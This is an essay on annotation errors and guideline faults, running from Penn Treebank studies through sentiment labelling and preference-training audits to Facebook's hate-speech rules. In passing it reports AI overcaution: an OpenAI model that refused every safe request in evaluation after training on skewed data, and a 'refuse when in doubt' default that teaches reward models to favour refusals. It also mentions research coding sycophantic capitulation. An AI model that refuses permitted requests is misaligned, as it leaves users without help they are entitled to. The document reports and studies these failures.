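In *Handling noisy training and testing data*, Blaheta (2002) sorted the many errors remaining in the Penn Treebank by what it would take to correct them.

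A program can find and correct what Blaheta calls Type A errors. In a phrase such as "started by the dealers", annotators had to label who did the starting. The guideline puts the label on "the dealers", but some annotators put it on "by the dealers". Their meaning is clear, so a program can move the label. Type B errors need a human, but anyone with the guideline can see the right answer. Some follow a pattern, such as confusing the past tense "hit" with the participle "hit", while others are isolated slips.

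Type C errors arise where the guideline's writers didn't foresee a construction or weren't clear about it, so annotators rely on their own intuitions. For example, English has almost no words besides "ago" that follow their noun phrase, as in "two years ago", and the treebank had no tag for such words. Annotators of six sections sometimes tagged "ago" as a preposition, while everyone else always tagged it as an adverb. Another label was meant for phrases that describe the manner of an action. Some annotators gave it to any adverb ending in "-ly", including "suddenly" and "significantly", apparently following a rule they had made up.

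Nobody can correct a Type C error by consulting the guideline, because someone must first decide what the guideline should require. Type C errors therefore come from guideline faults, while Types A and B are rater mistakes in the sense used here. But a guideline can also encourage rater mistakes, and Blaheta blames "unclear or counterintuitive guidelines" for Type A errors as well as Type C. The rule about "by the dealers" is clear, but most other labels of its kind go on the larger phrase, so annotators put this one there too. If many raters break a clear rule in the same way, changing the rule may take less work than retraining the raters.

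Blaheta also counted how often each cause occurred. Blaheta examined the cases in one section of the treebank where a program's labels for the grammatical function of phrases differed from the annotators' labels.

| Cause of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The program was wrong | 44% |
| The program received a wrong analysis of the sentence | 20% |
| The annotators were wrong | 18% |
| Type C: the guideline was silent or unclear, and annotators were inconsistent | 13% |
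| Dubious: a rarer case in which the guideline didn't clearly favour either label | 6% |

The last two rows total 19%, so by this count guideline faults caused about as many differences as annotators' mistakes did. But Blaheta examined only the places where the program and the annotators differed. If the program had learned one of the annotators' habitual mistakes, that mistake would not have appeared as a difference.

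### Six kinds of guideline fault

Type C covers gaps and ambiguities. An audit of preference training needs more categories, because a guideline can also be clear, complete and wrong.

| Fault | What is wrong with the guideline | Example in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | It doesn't cover a situation that raters meet. | Raters should favour responses that send users with chest pain to a doctor. Nothing covers a user who says that no doctor is within reach. |
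| Ambiguity | A rule has two reasonable readings. | Raters should prefer the "concise" response. Some choose the shorter one, others the one with less repetition. |
| Conflict | Two rules favour different responses, and neither has priority. | Raters should reward correcting a user's false belief and penalise unrequested advice. A user mentions a false belief in passing. |
| Wrong rule | A rule is clear, but the company would reject its results on reflection. | Raters should prefer the response with more citations, so a padded answer beats a better one with a single good source. |
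| Misleading example | The rule is sound, but its examples teach something else. | The rule is to prefer accurate answers. In every example the accurate answer is also a bulleted list. |
| Mixed versions | Labels made under different rules enter the same dataset unmarked. | Until March raters favoured refusing questions about drug doses, and from April they favoured answering them. |

An auditor can trace most suspicious labels to either the rater or the guideline by rereading the guideline, starting with the version in force when the rater made the label, because a later version can make a correct choice look like a mistake. If the text supports only one of the two responses and the rater chose the other, the rater made a mistake. If the text supports both or neither, the guideline has a gap, an ambiguity or a conflict. If the rater chose the response that the text supports but the company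 still objects to the label, the rule or its examples are at fault.

Gaps, ambiguities and conflicts in a guideline tend to make raters disagree, and mixed versions make labels inconsistent between batches. Wrong rules and misleading examples may cause no disagreement, so methods that search for inconsistent labels, including the next one, can miss them.

### The same words with different tags

The Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank is far too long for anyone to reread against the manual. Dickinson and Meurers (2003), in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, found a way to pick out the places worth rereading. Their program searches for strings of words that occur more than once and contain a word whose tag changes. They call these strings variation n-grams, where an n-gram is a string of *n* words. The method is easy to follow on five invented sentences:

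| Sentence | Annotator's tag |
|---|---|
| She wants to fend off a hostile bid today | "off": particle |
| They tried to fend off a hostile bid yesterday | "off": preposition |
| He stepped off a moving train | "off": preposition |
| Her firm has joined the trade group | "joined": past participle |
| Her rival joined the trade group | "joined": past tense |

The program starts by listing every word that has more than one tag, here "off" and "joined". It then adds a neighbouring word on either side and keeps the longer string only if it occurs at least twice and the tag still varies. "Off a" occurs three times, so it stays. "Off a moving" occurs once, so the program drops the sentence about the train. It continues adding words until none of the longer strings qualifies, which leaves "to fend off a hostile bid" and "joined the trade group".

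In the first of these strings, the same words surround "off" each time it occurs, so nothing nearby could justify two different tags, and one must be wrong. Santorini's pronoun test gives "fend it off", so "off" is a particle and the second annotator made a mistake. In the other string, "joined" comes first, and the word before it differs between the two sentences. "Has joined" needs a participle and "rival joined" a past tense, so both tags are right. Dickinson and Meurers therefore trust a variation less when it falls at either end of the string, a principle they call "distrust the fringe".

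In the Wall Street Journal text, Dickinson and Meurers looked at strings of six or more words and found 2,495 words with varying tags. They checked each by hand, and in 2,436 of them (98%) the variation was an error. Correcting these took 4,417 tag changes. The other 59 were genuine ambiguities, 57 of them at the end of a string. By comparison, only about 44% of the places flagged by an earlier method, based on rare tag sequences in the Penn Treebank, were errors. Dickinson and Meurers don't know what share of all the errors they found, because their method works only where the same words recur. Dickinson later extended the method from tags to whole trees in *Error Detection and Correction in Annotated Corpora* (2005).

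Dickinson and Meurers could work out the right tag in about 94% of the 2,436 cases. In the other 140, the two tags were clearly inconsistent, but the manual didn't settle which was right. Most of these were names. Annotators tagged "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" as singular 42 times and as plural 30 times, and "Motors" in "General Motors" as singular 35 times and as plural 51 times. Santorini's general rule is to check whether the noun takes a singular or a plural verb. But a company can take a singular verb even when the last word of its name is plural, so annotators had to guess whether to follow the verb or the form of the word.

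Annotators broke clear rules too. Dickinson and Meurers checked Santorini's rule that hyphenated modifiers are adjectives, which a program can do without any repeated strings. Annotators had followed the rule 8,605 times, but in another 2,466 cases they tagged a hyphenated word before a noun as a noun, and most of those cases broke the rule. In "stock-index futures", they tagged "stock-index" as an adjective 41 times and as a noun 36 times.

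These mistakes may have come from the automatic tagger that produced the first version of the tags, which annotators then corrected by hand. Dickinson and Meurers point out that someone correcting a machine's output will notice a repeated mistake in some places and miss it in others, which makes the data less consistent than it was before. Companies that ask raters to check an AI grader's labels can expect the same problem.

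### Are guidelines the main source of error?

In Blaheta's count, guideline faults are about as common as annotators' mistakes, while in Dickinson and Meurers's data they are much rarer. Neither study was designed to compare the two kinds of error, but Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006) set out to do so in *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*.

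Babarczy and Sampson independently tagged about 6,000 words of informal British writing, such as letters and reports. They used SUSANNE, a scheme of Sampson's with 333 tags and unusually precise definitions. Both knew the scheme about as well as anyone ever had, and they gave the same tag 97.4% of the time. The researchers then traced each of the 183 disagreements to a cause.

| Cause | Cases | Share |
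|---|---|---|
| An annotator lacked information needed to apply the rule | 59 | 32.2% |
| An annotator slipped or misjudged | 53 | 29.0% |
| The dictionary gave no guidance on words like "training" | 29 | 15.8% |
| The experiment itself, such as software that made it easy to skip a word | 21 | 11.5% |
| The scheme was inconsistent or vague | 15 | 8.2% |
| The scheme or dictionary needed a routine addition | 6 | 3.3% |

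In a typical slip, one annotator tagged "worth" in "worth four or five years of experience" as an adjective, although Sampson's manual explicitly makes it a preposition. Missing information mattered most for names, because the tag depends on who or what first bore the name. One annotator tagged "Medau" in "the Medau Society" as an organisation, not knowing that the society's exercise system was named after a man called Medau. Of the 15 cases of inconsistency or vagueness, 10 concerned acronyms such as "A.G.M.", for which two passages of the manual implied different tags.

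Babarczy and colleagues concluded that people's ability to follow the scheme limited annotation more than the precision of its definitions did. If we leave out the 21 cases that the experiment caused, the scheme was at fault in only 15 of 162, or 9%.

That figure depends on what counts as part of the guideline. SUSANNE's rules refer annotators to a dictionary, and the one in the experiment was small and had no definitions. Annotators often disagreed on whether "training" or "swimming" was a noun, because the dictionary allowed both tags and didn't explain when to use each. An auditor would treat a document that raters must follow as part of the guideline. Adding the 29 such cases and the six routine additions raises the guideline's share to 50 of 162, or 31%. The rule about names is harder to classify, because it gives one right answer but raters can't find it without research that few of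 them will do. If we count such rules as faults too, the guideline's share rises to 67%.

The annotators' expertise also affects the result. Sampson had written the scheme, and people who share an unwritten understanding will often agree where the text is vague. Newcomers would have trouble with more of the gaps in the text, but they would also make more slips, so the share of disagreements caused by the guidelines could be higher or lower in an ordinary project. Because the researchers started from disagreements, they could not have detected a wrong rule that both annotators followed.

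In a further experiment, one annotator chose each tag from a menu while the other corrected the output of an automatic tagger. Their agreement at a coarser level of detail was 96.3% on one text and 95.4% on another, compared with 98.0% when both had used the menu. Most of the drop came from words that the tagger's dictionary treated differently from SUSANNE, such as "disturbing", which it could tag as an adjective where SUSANNE requires a participle. Excluding these differences, agreement was 98.1% and 97.3%. The annotators had caught the tagger's ordinary mistakes about as well as they avoided their own, but they had often left tags that followed its conventions instead of SUSANNE's. Raters who correct labels drafted by an AI grader might likewise catch its ordinary mistakes but accept its interpretation of a rule.

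In *Definitional and human constraints on structural annotation of English*, Sampson and Babarczy (2008) repeated the comparison for the structure of whole sentences and again found that following a well-defined scheme was harder than defining one. They also found that for many sentences, the choice between two possible analyses makes no practical difference. Classifying the function that each part of a clause performs was much harder than the other tasks.

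### Near-total agreement, and its price

Voutilainen and Järvinen (1995), in *Specifying a shallow grammatical representation for parsing purposes*, tested whether two experts could agree on everything. Some linguists believed that several percent of words would remain in dispute even after discussion. A program listed the possible analyses of each word in three texts, 6,071 words in all, from a newspaper, a software manual and a scientific magazine. The two authors chose among these analyses independently. They then reviewed their differences together and decided whether each came from inattention, a gap in the annotation manual or an undecidable sentence. They filled any gaps they found in the manual.

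The annotators initially agreed on 99.2% of words for parts of speech and word forms, and on 96.8% for syntax, meaning the role of each word in its sentence. After discussion, they agreed on 100% of both. Most of the differences were slips. The manual needed only three additions for word forms and seven for syntax, where it had started with twelve entries. Initial disagreement on syntax fell from 4.2% in the first text to 2.6% in the last.

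These results are less remarkable than they look. The program offered only one analysis for most words, so the authors could not disagree about them. Where they had a choice, they initially differed on about 2% of words for word forms and 7% for syntax. The final 100% also includes 32 words for which they agreed to accept two syntactic analyses. Their scheme leaves out some distinctions that caused trouble elsewhere, including several between nouns, adjectives and participles ending in "-ing". Voutilainen and Järvinen say that near-total agreement requires a scheme based on structural distinctions, with the most frequent problem cases written down. As with the 90% rule in OntoNotes, some of the agreement may come from dropping distinctions that people dispute.

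Still, the experiment is good evidence against rewriting a guideline whenever raters disagree. Two people read the disputed cases with the manual open, and usually one of them saw at once that they had made a mistake.

### From grammar to values

A company could use the same procedure on preference data. Two reviewers would judge a sample of comparisons independently, then reread the guideline together and record a cause for each disagreement. They might find, as with the acronyms, that one conflict causes most of them. It also helps to report errors for each rule separately, because an overall error rate can hide differences between rules. UCREL, a research centre at Lancaster University, did this for the tags in the British National Corpus. It estimated that the tag for "did" was almost never wrong, while 15% of the tags for the base form of ordinary verbs were.

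The proportions of guideline faults and rater mistakes may be different in preference data, though. Santorini's pronoun test works because almost all English speakers reject "fend off it". No such test shows whether a response is "appropriately warm", so reviewers who reread that phrase may well find that it supports both choices. Even in linguistics, rules become harder to write as the task moves from form towards meaning. In *Designing and Evaluating a Semantic Annotation Scheme for Compound Nouns*, Ó Séaghdha had two annotators classify how the nouns in a compound are related. He could improve the guidelines for some of their disagreements, but the rest were of so many rare kinds that he thought complete guidelines infeasible. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Annotator disagreement in RST annotation schemes*, report significant disagreement about how the parts of a text relate to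 each other, even in collections that experts annotated.

Treebank builders can also settle many disputes simply by making a rule. Voutilainen and Järvinen decided that a number between commas after a name counts as a modifier of the name, not as a second way of naming the same thing. The opposite rule might have worked just as well if everyone had followed it. A company can settle date formats the same way. But if it has to decide whether a chatbot should tell a frightened patient the survival rate for their cancer, the two possible rules would lead the chatbot to behave differently, and one of the rules may harm people however consistently raters apply it.

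The right tag for "off" in "fend off a hostile bid" won't change between two batches of labels, so a change in how annotators tag it is a warning sign. But values can change, and Abercrombie and colleagues mention the #MeToo movement as an event that could shift a whole population's judgements, so that raters agree with each other but no longer with their own earlier labels. An auditor who finds such a shift would have to rule out a new version of the guideline before concluding that the raters had changed their minds.

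The kind of discussion that brought Voutilainen and Järvinen to 100% agreement is suitable when raters are applying the designers' judgement to new cases. But if the company has asked raters for their own reactions, discussion would only persuade some of them to report someone else's.

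## Ambiguous and incomplete instructions

Raters can correct their own slips by rereading a guideline together, but some passages don't contain a single answer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their landlord wants them out by Friday and asks what to do. The guideline has a gap if it covers medical and financial questions but has no rule for legal ones. It has an ambiguity if raters must prefer "direct" advice, which some take to mean blunt advice and others advice that doesn't send the user to a lawyer. It has a conflict if one rule rewards answering the question and another rewards referring legal problems to a lawyer.

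A company can fill a gap in its guidelines with a new rule, but it has to resolve an ambiguity by choosing one reading and a conflict by deciding which rule comes first. It is also more likely to hear about a gap than an ambiguity, because a rater who finds no rule usually knows it and can ask, while a rater who reads "direct" as "blunt" may never suspect that a colleague reads it differently.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from the material rather than the guideline. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes this distinction for a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a speaker thinks a report shows that "we" have had a very productive and successful year, and annotators judge whether the report therefore shows that we need to be productive to succeed. The answer depends on how plausible the annotator finds the link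 between the two, and rewording the instructions won't settle that.

### Bad news in a neutral tone

Sentiment annotation is a good test case because projects often ask annotators only whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, lists sentences for which this question has no clear answer, such as "The war has created millions of refugees". The event is terrible and will sadden most readers, but the speaker shows no feeling. Annotators following the same instruction will therefore choose "negative" if they label the event or the reader's reaction, but may choose "neutral" if they label the speaker's mood.

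Other sentences on the list would expose a conflict or a gap in a guideline. The speaker of "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed" is cheerful but expresses a hostile opinion, so a guideline that tells annotators to label both mood and opinion with one word needs to specify which takes priority. Many guidelines also have no rule for retweets, even though people may retweet a remark without agreeing with it.

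Mohammad proposes two replacements for the short question. In the simpler one, annotators label the speaker's language as positive, negative, mocking, mixed, or neither positive nor negative. They should pick the answer most people would accept and ignore whether they share the speaker's views. A German football fan should therefore mark "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" as positive. But the sentence about refugees is still difficult, because annotators have to decide whether a plain report of a disaster counts as negative language.

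The longer version has separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the target of the opinion, the speaker's attitude to that target, and how most people regard it. An annotator can then record that the speaker's mood is unknown and that most people would consider the war a bad thing. This version is more complex, and Mohammad expects crowdworkers to have trouble telling some of the questions apart. Mohammad also warns that detailed instructions can backfire when annotators don't understand the subtleties or don't care about them. The guide gives no agreement figures for either version.

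Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013), in *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, measured annotator agreement as they clarified a task. They collected 1,592 quotations from English-language newspapers, each by a known speaker about a known person or organisation. In the first experiments, annotators agreed on fewer than half. The researchers then told them to label only the sentiment towards that person or organisation and to ignore whether the news itself was good or bad, and agreement rose to as much as 60%. After further clarifications, including an instruction not to interpret the quotation or use background knowledge, it reached 81%.

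The annotators agreed on 1,292 quotations and labelled two thirds of them (865) "objective". If they used the labels at about those rates throughout, they would have agreed half the time by chance, which puts chance-corrected agreement (kappa) at roughly 0.62. They also seem to have broken the rule about background knowledge in the same way. They found sentiment in a quotation about activists "giving out food products to voters", which is a criticism only to someone who knows that parties can buy votes with food. Some of the 81% agreement may therefore come from background knowledge the annotators already shared.

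Balahur and colleagues distinguished the views of the author, the reader and the text, and chose the text's. Van Hee, De Clercq and Hoste (2021) chose the reader's view in *Exploring Implicit Sentiment Evoked by Fine-grained News Events*, where annotators labelled the feeling that each event in Dutch-language news would evoke. Three annotators agreed 82% of the time on a sample of 171 events (kappa 0.69) and, on average, labelled only 24% of them neutral.

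Two projects resolved the same ambiguity in opposite ways and reached nearly the same raw agreement, but their labels were very different. The instruction can't explain the whole difference, because quotations and reports of events are different kinds of text. Choosing the reader's viewpoint also meant specifying which reader, so Van Hee and colleagues had to add a rule that annotators should take a European or Western viewpoint.

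In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had crowdworkers rate about 10,000 sentences twice, once for the writer's emotion and once for the emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader. For example, a report that Italy beat France in a World Cup final may be neutral for the journalist but not for Italian and French readers. Ratings of the reader's emotion were further from neutral and correlated slightly better with the average rating (0.634 against 0.605), although individual ratings lay further from that average. Buechel and Hahn conclude that the reader's perspective is superior, which is sensible for a project that can use either kind of label. But a company that wants its chatbot to notice when a user is upset needs labels for the writer's emotion, even if raters agree less on them.

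### How much clearer wording helps

Agreement can rise because the instructions improve or because annotators talk to each other. *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023) gives figures that help to separate the two. Seven annotators judged whether sentences were subjective or objective. In a first pilot, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.40. They then discussed the difficult sentences and refined the guideline. In a second pilot, alpha was 0.53 for annotators who saw only the sentence and 0.38 for those who also saw the article, perhaps because a clearly subjective passage made them more inclined to call a neighbouring ambiguous sentence subjective. With the finished guideline, alpha on the whole corpus was 0.51. Pairs of annotators then discussed the sentences they disagreed on, and alpha rose to 0.83.

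By these figures, the written rules added about 0.1 and the conversations about 0.3. The comparison is rough because each round used different articles. But a company that reports only the second figure will overestimate how well its guideline works, since new raters would have the text without the conversations.

Antici and colleagues adapted their guideline from one written for an Italian corpus, but the Italian guideline had no explicit rule for quotations. They added a rule that quotations are objective, because the writer of the article didn't create them. They also counted writers' statements about their own feelings as objective, because nobody is a better source. An earlier scheme had counted such statements as subjective. Either rule is usable if everyone follows it, but the researchers had to relabel the affected Italian sentences by hand before they could train a model on both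 corpora.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reports a larger gain in agreement from rewording. Coders used one of its rubrics to judge whether a model's change of position was principled or a capitulation, and their kappa in a pilot was 0.52. The researchers then required a verbatim quotation to support the code "principled", added a code for borderline cases, and told coders to choose "capitulation" whenever the basis for the change was ambiguous. Kappa rose to 0.74. It also rose on the other two rubrics, from 0.71 to 0.78 and from 0.68 to 0.81. The revisions don't appear to concern those rubrics, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

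The default to "capitulation" can replace disagreement with bias. If 20 cases in 100 are ambiguous, and the model had a principled reason in half of those, coders who follow the default will agree on all 20 and be wrong about 10. Similarly, if a preference guideline tells raters to choose the refusal when in doubt, they will agree more often, and the reward model will learn to score refusals above answers in borderline cases.

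### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Sentiment annotators usually choose a label from a short list. Raters who compare chatbot responses may have to weigh many considerations at once, and Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, propose a way to measure how much this leaves to them. They take a list of principles and ask, for each comparison and each principle separately, which response adheres to it better. Write $v_c = 1$ if principle $c$ favours response $A$, $v_c = -1$ if it favours $B$, and $v_c = 0$ if it favours neither. Every comparison then falls into one of three classes:

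| Class | Condition | What is left to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one $v_c$ is not 0, and no two have opposite signs | Nothing, if the principles are right |
| Conflict | At least one $v_c$ is 1 and at least one is −1 | Which principle should win |
| Indifference | Every $v_c$ is 0 | Everything |

Principles conflict when they favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring users to experts. Indifference, where no principle favours either response, corresponds to a gap in the guidelines. This classification leaves out ambiguity because it assumes an oracle, a judge that can always determine which response a principle favours.

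If a rater chooses the response that a consensus counts against, Buyl and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. A rater's arbitrariness is the rate of such choices:

$$\mathrm{DA}(a) = P\big(a \text{ chooses against the consensus} \mid \text{there is a consensus and } a \text{ has a preference}\big)$$

For conflicts, they calculate how often one principle wins. The supremacy of $c$ over $c'$, written $\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}$, is the share of conflicts between the two in which the rater chooses the response that $c$ favours. From all these shares they work out a priority weight $w_c$ for each principle, so that as nearly as possible

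$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'} \approx \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles as the contestants in place of responses.

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, both publicly available safety datasets. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers took 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project for gathering principles from users. They used the language model GPT-4o as the oracle.

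Principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons. In HH-RLHF, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm. Raters did not favor any principle in all its conflicts. Where there was a consensus among the principles, human raters went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

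### Were the raters arbitrary?

Buyl and colleagues infer that raters often used their discretion arbitrarily, and they liken current practice to a kangaroo court. But the researchers chose the 21 principles afterwards, and Anthropic had mostly left the meaning of "harmful" to its crowdworkers. The raters therefore had no text of the principles to misread or ignore, contrary to what *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) suggests, and these figures don't show how often they broke a clear rule.

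A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither answer. Each principle favored neither answer in more than half of the comparisons. Suppose two answers about a sore knee are equally helpful, but one adds that it isn't official medical advice and the other is kinder. The list has no principle about kindness, so if GPT-4o applies only the principle against posing as a professional, a rater who prefers the kinder answer counts as arbitrary.

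The oracle, GPT-4o, can also apply a principle oddly, even though Buyl and colleagues found that its verdicts seldom changed when they swapped the order of the responses. In one example, a user asked whether government officials face the same traffic rules as everyone else. GPT-4o judged that "support democracy" favoured a short yes with advice to check the law over a longer, more speculative answer. Many people would say that democracy had nothing to do with the choice.

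The researchers also asked several language models which response was better, without showing them the principles. The results suggest roughly how much a careful judge can disagree with GPT-4o's consensus.

| Judge | Against the consensus, HH-RLHF | Against the consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
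| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o nearly always agreed with the consensus because the consensus consisted of its own verdicts. The other two models disagreed with it several times as often as GPT-4o did, and human raters disagreed even more often. But the human and model rates aren't directly comparable, because the models could answer that neither response was clearly better, and the measure excludes those answers. Every human label marks one response as better, even in close cases where a model could abstain.

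Inconsistent raters could explain some of the remaining difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two other datasets in which people scored responses, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In PluriHarms, they differed by that much on about a third of the pairs. Raters who vary this much will sometimes make choices that conflict with a list of principles, whatever principles it contains.

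A rater can also match the consensus without having the principle in mind. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one label can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. A rater may reject a racist answer because it is too long, and the supremacy scores will still count that choice toward the principle against racism.

The conflict rate also depends on which principles are on the list. One of the 21 principles puts the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Nobody could follow both, and a company that adopted only one of them would have fewer conflicts.

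The PKU-SafeRLHF project sorted harms into 19 categories and collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and its raters went against the consensus half as often as those in the other dataset. More structured instructions may have helped, but the responses and raters were also different. The measures would be more informative if a company applied them to the guideline its raters actually used and had people check a sample of the oracle's verdicts. A high rate of choices against the consensus would then be a good reason to reread those comparisons, but it would not prove that the raters were careless.

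### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no questions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes a gap in real preference instructions. When raters ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues use the case to illustrate how raters fall back on personal biases when instructions are underspecified. They don't quote the instruction, but if it had no rule about the user's location, the raters who chose the US number broke no rule, and retraining them on the same text would not have changed their choice.

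In the same project, OpenAI told annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt, but its initial instructions didn't specify how often to include a refusal of a safe request as an example of a bad response. Reviewing individual labels could not have revealed this omission. Only a third of the data for safe requests included such an example, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The first model OpenAI trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation set, although the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers corrected the data by inserting refusals as bad examples and then trained a second model.

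Their alternative was to split the policy into statements that are either true or false of a response, which they call propositions. Examples are that the response "contains a short apology", that it refuses, or that it criticises the user's morals. Written rules then rank the combinations. For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified version puts a refusal without judgemental language first, a judgemental refusal second, and compliance last. An AI grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

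$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities and some combinations of them, and the $w_i$ are weights. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic responses so that the total reward would rank them as the policy requires. They labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's prompts.

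OpenAI researchers then judged responses from three models without knowing which model had produced each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a model needs to do well on both to score highly.

| Model | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
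| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model with human safety labels was the safest but refused about 15% of safe requests. Even the model without safety data scored higher on F1, which treats unsafe answers and refusals of safe requests as equally serious. A company that worries more about unsafe answers might still prefer the human-label model. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, an automated check found no unsafe content in 99.8% of the human-label model's responses, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based model.

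The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clearer wording either. The human annotators had detailed scoring instructions and several months of experience with similar ones. The rule-based method changed the judge as well as the wording. It also added the result directly to the reward instead of first training a reward model on it.

Still, the method can reduce ambiguity and conflicts between criteria. "Contains a short apology" has fewer readings than "refuses appropriately", and the ranking settles in advance whether a rude refusal beats compliance. The questions still need a competent grader. On the hand-labelled responses, the largest grader classified propositions with 93.6% accuracy and the smallest with 43.8%. Splitting a policy also doesn't reveal what its writers forgot. A list with a question about whether the response offers a hotline, but none about whether the user can call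 it, would reward giving the US number wherever the user lives.

### When vagueness is useful

Razeghi argues that adding rules can never remove the need for judgement, because a general rule doesn't determine how it applies to a particular case, and someone must still decide which rule takes precedence. Buyl and colleagues make a similar point from legal theory, where many writers hold that courts need some discretion to work. They add that new principles reduce indifference but probably increase conflict.

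A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of $n$ rules favours one of the two responses with probability $p$, independently of the others and equally often in each direction. Then

$$P(\text{no rule applies}) = (1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{conflict}) = 1 - 2\left(1-\tfrac{p}{2}\right)^n + (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$ and 5 rules, no rule applies in 59% of comparisons and rules conflict in 4%. With 20 rules, the figures are 12% and 40%. The share of comparisons with one clear answer rises only from 37% to 47%, so the new rules mostly replace gaps with conflicts. Rules with similar purposes tend to favour the same response, which is probably one reason the 21 principles in the two safety datasets conflicted less than this model predicts.

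A precise rule can also be worse than a vague one. "Prefer the response that includes a crisis hotline number" is easy to apply, but it would have rewarded the US number even for users in other countries. "Prefer the response that directs the user to help they can reach" leaves more to raters' judgment but gives them a reason to consider where the user lives. Mu and colleagues accept that explicit rules are hard to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay. They suggest using rules to check features that are easy to detect, such as slang, and human preferences to judge qualities such as coherence.

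These are good arguments for leaving some decisions to raters, but they don't justify every vague phrase. Raters with little instruction tend to apply their own views, as the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. A company may want those views on what makes an essay coherent, but it is less likely to want them on whether to refuse a question about drug doses. It may have left that second decision to raters without noticing that the guideline didn't settle it.

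Razeghi recommends keeping a record of why one principle overrode another, much as judges give reasons for their decisions. In preference training, raters could name the rule that decided each comparison and any rule that favoured the other response. If many comparisons had no deciding rule, that would indicate a gap in the guidelines, and if the same two rules repeatedly appeared on opposite sides, that would indicate a conflict. Ambiguities would be harder to find this way, because a rater who takes "direct" to mean blunt and one who takes it to mean "without a lawyer" would name the same rule.

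## Clear instructions with the wrong content

A rule can be unambiguous, cover the case at hand, conflict with nothing else in the guideline, and still reward the wrong response. Raters have no reason to ask about such a rule, and checking whether raters agree won't reveal the error. Social media companies met this problem before AI developers did, because thousands of moderators were applying the companies' rules to public posts.

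### Facebook's protected groups

In their ProPublica article *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, Angwin and Grassegger (2017) used internal training documents to explain some of Facebook's odder decisions. They write that in 2008 moderators had a single page of rules, ending with an instruction to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year, thought this wasn't rigorous enough. By the time he left in 2013, the rulebook had 15,000 words.

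The later rule on hate speech listed protected traits, including race, sex, religious affiliation, national origin and sexual orientation. Moderators deleted curses, slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack on a group if every trait that defined the group was on the list. If any of those traits wasn't, the group was a "subset", and users had much more freedom to attack it. One training slide asked trainees to pick the protected group from female drivers, black children and white men. The right answer was white men because, as ProPublica explained in a follow-up later that year, race and sex were both on the list but age was not.

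After a terrorist attack in London, US congressman Clay Higgins wrote a post calling for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims. Facebook left it up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. When the poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook removed the post and disabled her account for seven days.

According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook made the exception for subsets because some of them, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive, and because its default was to allow speech. The decision did not come from any thought about black children. The writers seem to have had a mild case in mind, such as a joke about women's driving, and wrote a rule that also covered calls to kill people. The most obvious alternative, protecting any group with at least one listed trait, would have failed in other cases.

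| Group attacked | Defining traits | Protected if all traits are listed | Protected if any trait is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Black children | Race, age | No | Yes |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving | No | Yes |
| Male murderers | Sex, crime | No | Yes |

Under the second rule, moderators would have to delete curses aimed at male murderers. Both rules depend only on the group attacked, not on how serious the attack is. After Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, Facebook did write a rule for migrants that depended on both the group and the severity. It protected migrants from calls for violence and from dehumanising generalisations, but not from calls for their exclusion. The rule was so precise that users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth".

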